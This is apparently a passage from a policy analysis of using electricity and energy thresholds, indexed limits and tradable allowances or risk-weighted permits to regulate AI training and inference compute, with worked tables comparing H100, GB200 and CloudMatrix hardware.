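MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. The treaty's supporters would look for them using sales records, reports from owners, interviews with technicians and police investigations, not electricity meters. They also considered a staged version, in which owners declare sites of more than 100,000 chips within 10 days and sites of more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. Power thresholds could help with both stages, but staging would give owners of smaller clusters time to hide them.

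The treaty's limit may be too strict even for people who share its aims, and its supporters expect that officials would revise it. Anyone who wants to control clusters that small will have to count chips.

### Indexing the threshold

One remedy for drift is to lower the threshold on a schedule. If the starting threshold is $T_0$ and computing per watt grows by a factor $g$ each year, the threshold after $n$ years is

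$$T_n = \frac{T_0}{g^n}$$

With $g = 1.34$, 177 megawatts becomes 41 after five years. A 41-megawatt site could then perform $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second if the true rate is 1.43, but only $0.7 \times 10^{20}$ if it is 1.25. An error of that size is acceptable for a first filter, and officials could correct the index every year or two.

The index is less fair to individual operators. A company that kept its H100s for five years would cross the 41-megawatt threshold with about 23,000 chips, less than a quarter of the original number. New chips also arrive in jumps, while the index falls smoothly. A regulator could avoid both problems by setting a separate megawatt limit for each type of chip. But it would then need an inventory of every site's chips, which would let it calculate operations per second directly.

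An index also works only if the law lets someone change the threshold. Texas's commission may lower its threshold but not raise it, so it could follow a falling index but could not use a rising one to keep up with the frontier.

### Operations or energy, whichever comes first

A rule could instead cover any training run that uses either $10^{26}$ operations or 123 GWh, the energy that many operations take on H100s at their rated power. The draft treaty already applies a similar principle to number formats, counting operations either as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

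| Training run | Reported operations | Energy | Over $10^{26}$ operations? | Over 123 GWh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, honest report | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ | 141 GWh | yes | yes |
| H100s, utilisation falsely halved | $0.7 \times 10^{26}$ | 141 GWh | no | yes |
| GB200s, honest report | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ | 112 GWh | yes | no |
| CloudMatrix, honest report | $0.7 \times 10^{26}$ | 139 GWh | no | yes |

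*The H100 rows use the run from the sample report, at measured power.*

The advantage of energy units is that the electricity meter still records the energy when a developer understates utilisation (second row). The disadvantage is that an honest developer with less efficient chips comes under the rule after far fewer operations (last row).

Raising the energy limit to 200 GWh would be fair to the CloudMatrix run, but the limit would no longer catch the false report. No single energy limit can do both while hardware efficiency differs this much. The energy limit also stops working if nobody lowers it as hardware improves. In five years, $10^{26}$ operations may take only 28 GWh, so a developer could leave three quarters of a much larger run out of its report and still stay under both limits.

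The opposite rule, which applies only when a run exceeds both limits, would be easier on developers with inefficient chips. It would also exempt the GB200 run in the table, although that run performed as many operations as the honest H100 run. California's vetoed bill had the same problem, but because of falling rental prices rather than better chips.

### Energy as a trigger for closer measurement

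Energy is easier to use for a threshold if crossing it only requires a site's operator to answer further questions, such as which chips the site has and whether anyone trains large models on them. The threshold then needs to be low enough to include any site that could complete the run in question within a reasonable time. The minimum power such a site needs is the run's energy divided by that time.

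On GB200s, $10^{26}$ operations take about 80 GWh. A site needs 33 megawatts to finish that run in 100 days (2,400 hours), and only 3.3 megawatts for a run at the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. PJM's register starts at 50 megawatts, so it would leave out some sites that could complete the larger run and many that could complete the smaller one. After five years of hardware improvement, the larger run would need only about 8 megawatts.

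A trigger drifts like any other energy threshold, but its errors do less harm. A site flagged by mistake under a trigger has to fill in a form, while a site restricted by mistake under a cap may have to switch off machines. A regulator can therefore set the trigger well below the calculated figure and accept some false alarms.

According to Prisco, a pilot survey by the US Energy Information Administration already asks 196 companies some of the follow-up questions, covering grid electricity, on-site generation, cooling efficiency and computing equipment, and a mandatory national survey is due to follow. Combining the answers with PJM's register would give officials a good list of sites to examine, but not a list of models.

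### Split sites and other loads

An operator can avoid a rule that applies to single sites by using several sites. Florida counts the combined load of all companies that share a location and forbids customers from splitting one location's load into smaller connections. But it does not add together loads at different locations, even if one customer owns them all. FSU College of Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold* notes that this distinction may matter when developers plan projects with several buildings, parcels or phases.

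Florida's choice makes sense for electricity and water, because two distant sites strain different power lines and rivers. The same choice would leave a serious gap in an AI rule, because a 177-megawatt cluster split among four locations would draw about 44 megawatts at each and fall below both the Florida and Texas thresholds. Training one model across distant sites is harder because the links between them are slower than those inside a building, but a developer could also run separate jobs at each site.

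The draft treaty deals with splitting by counting chips together if they are in the same place, have fast links between machines, or are networked to work on one job. An electricity meter can show only the location. An energy limit on a whole training run handles splitting better because kilowatt-hours can be added across sites, but the developer or its cloud companies would have to say which sites took part.

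Rules written for the grid may also leave out power that a site generates itself, which makes them unsuitable for regulating AI even if their threshold is right. A site that uses 150 megawatts and generates 110 of them draws only 40 from the grid. A grid operator may care mainly about the grid draw, but an AI regulator needs to know the total.

Megawatt thresholds also cover sites unrelated to AI. The Texas law applies to any large customer, and NERC's proposed class includes cryptocurrency mines. Regulators or utilities can ask customers what they use the power for, as Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, does with its separate rate for cryptocurrency mining. If the utility later finds mining at a site connected for another use, the customer can face different costs. This approach would be harder to apply to AI, because a data centre can switch the same chips from ordinary cloud work to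 training without changing its connection.

### Tradable allowances for AI

A threshold determines which companies have duties, whereas a cap limits the total that all of them may use. Under cap-and-trade, a government issues a limited number of allowances, and companies that don't need all of theirs can sell the rest. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose such a system to reduce emissions from AI and help small companies compete. It would cover inference but not training, because they think a cap on development would harm research.

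Each company would receive free allowances according to a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i$$

$O_i$ is the company's output, measured in FLOP. $B$ is the benchmark, the power or energy that a reasonably efficient company needs per operation. $C_i$ is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which officials could raise for companies that use clean energy or lower for companies with past violations. Officials would give allowances away because companies might otherwise move abroad to avoid buying them, a problem the paper calls "AI leakage".

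Bornstein and Bedi use FLOP to decide which companies take part and to measure their output. They state the allowances in power, such as ten one-megawatt allowances for a year, and the benchmark in watts per FLOP. These units don't quite fit together, since a watt is a rate and a FLOP is an amount. If a company with ten allowances draws 20 megawatts for half the year and nothing for the rest, it exceeds its power limit for six months but uses the same energy over the year as if it had drawn ten megawatts throughout.

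Stating the allowances in megawatt-hours and the benchmark in joules per FLOP would solve this. An allowance of one megawatt for a year would become 8,760 megawatt-hours. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses about 850 megawatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion prompts, an average of 35 megawatts. OpenAI would therefore need 35 of the one-megawatt allowances, or about 310,000 megawatt-hours a year.

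Suppose three companies each perform $10^{27}$ operations a year, and officials set the benchmark at the H100's level. The energy figures below come from the earlier training examples, so they are only illustrative for inference.

| Hardware | Energy needed | Allowances received | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 800 GWh | 1,230 GWh | 430 to sell |
| H100 | 1,230 GWh | 1,230 GWh | 0 |
| CloudMatrix | 1,980 GWh | 1,230 GWh | 750 short |

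The CloudMatrix company can buy the 430 GWh that the GB200 company doesn't need. It is still 320 GWh short, so it has to cut its computing by about 16 per cent or improve its efficiency.

### Does the cap limit computing?

The number of operations a company can perform with its allowances depends on $E_i$, its own energy use per operation:

$$F_i = \frac{A_i}{E_i} = O_i \times C_i \times \frac{B}{E_i}$$

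Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient. Under the formula, a company then has to compute less only if its own energy use per operation falls by a smaller proportion than the benchmark. If both fall by a quarter, $B/E_i$ and $F_i$ stay the same. The formula therefore doesn't support their expectation that a falling benchmark will reduce the total number of operations.

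If $O_i$ is current output, a company that performs more operations receives more allowances, so the system limits energy per operation but not total energy. If $O_i$ is an average of past years' output, the system does cap total energy, but a new company with no past output receives no allowances. A government that wants a firm cap on total energy would have to fix the number of allowances first and then divide them among companies.

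The paper also offers a proof that its system reduces computing. It assumes that a company performing $x$ operations suffers a loss of $x^{-k}$ from its models' errors and pays a cost $a$ for each operation. The constant $k$ describes how quickly more computing reduces errors. Without allowances, the company does best with

$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

With tradable allowances at a price $b$ per operation, it does best with

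$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

The new value of $x^*$ is smaller because every operation uses up an allowance that the company could have sold. For example, if $k = 1$, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.03$, $x^*$ falls from 10 to 5.

The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that companies use less of something when its price rises. The proof takes the allowance price as given, and the number of allowances doesn't appear in either result, though in a real market that number would determine the price. A tax equal to the allowance price would have the same effect.

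In the proof, the price applies to each operation, so it also gives companies no reason to buy chips that use less energy per operation. With energy allowances, the price per operation would depend on the chip. If a new chip halved the energy per operation in the example, $b$ would fall to 0.015 and $x^*$ would rise from 5 to 6.3. The company would do 26 per cent more computing with 37 per cent less energy, which would suit an environmental regulator but not one trying to limit computing.

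Bornstein and Bedi would let companies keep unused allowances for later years. An allowance for a fixed number of operations covers the same amount of computing whenever it is used, but an energy allowance saved for five years could cover more than four times as much as it would have at the start. An energy cap meant to restrain AI would therefore need allowances that expire or lose value.

A price on energy use might also have to be high to change what large developers do. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. For an H100, that is about 9 cents an hour, or 5 per cent of the \$1.80 rent assumed earlier. A binding cap could push the price of allowances well above the proposed tax if companies competed for them.

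### Permits weighted by risk

In the World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph applies permits to training instead. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute those runs may use in a given period. Developers would obtain tradable permits, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer for the same amount of compute.

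Christoph denominates the permits in "compute units" but does not define the unit. He notes that cloud providers already track use by the GPU-hour, a unit that would need a conversion between chips. The choice of unit could undo the risk weighting. The next table shows how, using invented multipliers for two developers that each perform $10^{26}$ operations.

| | Stronger safeguards, CloudMatrix | Weaker safeguards, GB200 |
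|---|---|---|
| Risk multiplier | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Permits in operations | $0.75 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Energy used | 198 GWh | 80 GWh |
| Permits in energy | 149 GWh | 120 GWh |

The developer with weaker safeguards needs twice as many permits as its competitor if regulators count operations, but fewer if they count energy, because the difference in the chips' energy efficiency outweighs the difference in safety. Operations are clearly the better unit for permits based on the risk of individual models.

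Energy could still help with enforcement. Christoph would use random audits and rising penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If a regulator audits one run in twenty, the penalty must exceed twenty times the cost of the missing permits for cheating to lose money on average. Electricity records could help the regulator choose which runs to audit and so catch more cheating. They would be less useful against a developer that splits one large run into many small ones, a danger Christoph acknowledges.

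Christoph also accepts that "compute is not harm", which limits the comparison with carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but equal amounts of training compute can produce a medical model or a cyberweapon. The risk multiplier is meant to correct for this. Before training, officials could base it only on the developer's safeguards and earlier models, and would have to adjust it later.

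### Who benefits from efficient chips

An energy cap rewards better cooling as well as better chips. At a PUE of 1.09, Google's average, the 177-megawatt limit allows about 116,000 H100s, but at the industry average of 1.52 it allows only 83,000. Operators in hot countries would be at a disadvantage unless the regulator measured energy at the computing equipment.

Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling allowances, and a few probably would. But a company's surplus depends on how much computing it does as well as how efficiently, so large companies would have far more to sell. They can also buy the newest chips first and run the most efficient buildings. Small companies and universities that rent older hardware might have to buy allowances from them.

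Countries that can't buy the best chips would fare worse under energy caps. China would have reason to reject an equal limit in megawatts, since American developers could do about 2.5 times as much computing on GB200s as Chinese developers could on CloudMatrix systems. An equal limit in operations would be fairer in the amount of computing it allowed, but it would let Chinese sites use about 2.5 times as much electricity.

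Restrictions can also lead developers to find methods that need less computing. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US export controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and give DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design as an example. They see this as evidence that modest incentives could make AI cheaper and cleaner. But such methods also help developers stay under a threshold, which should concern a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities.

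Under Christoph's proposal, governments would auction the permits and spend some of the revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. This could give poorer countries some influence over AI without an industry of their own. If governments instead gave out free allowances based on past output, most would go to companies in the few countries that already have large data centres. Christoph doesn't say how governments would divide the auction revenue, and countries where the largest developers are based may want to keep it.

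Officials could use Bornstein and Bedi's assistance factor to compensate for inferior hardware. In the three-company example, a factor of 1.61 would allow the CloudMatrix company all the energy it needs, but would also remove most of the company's reason to buy better chips. If every company received a factor matched to its own hardware, the energy cap would become a cap on operations.
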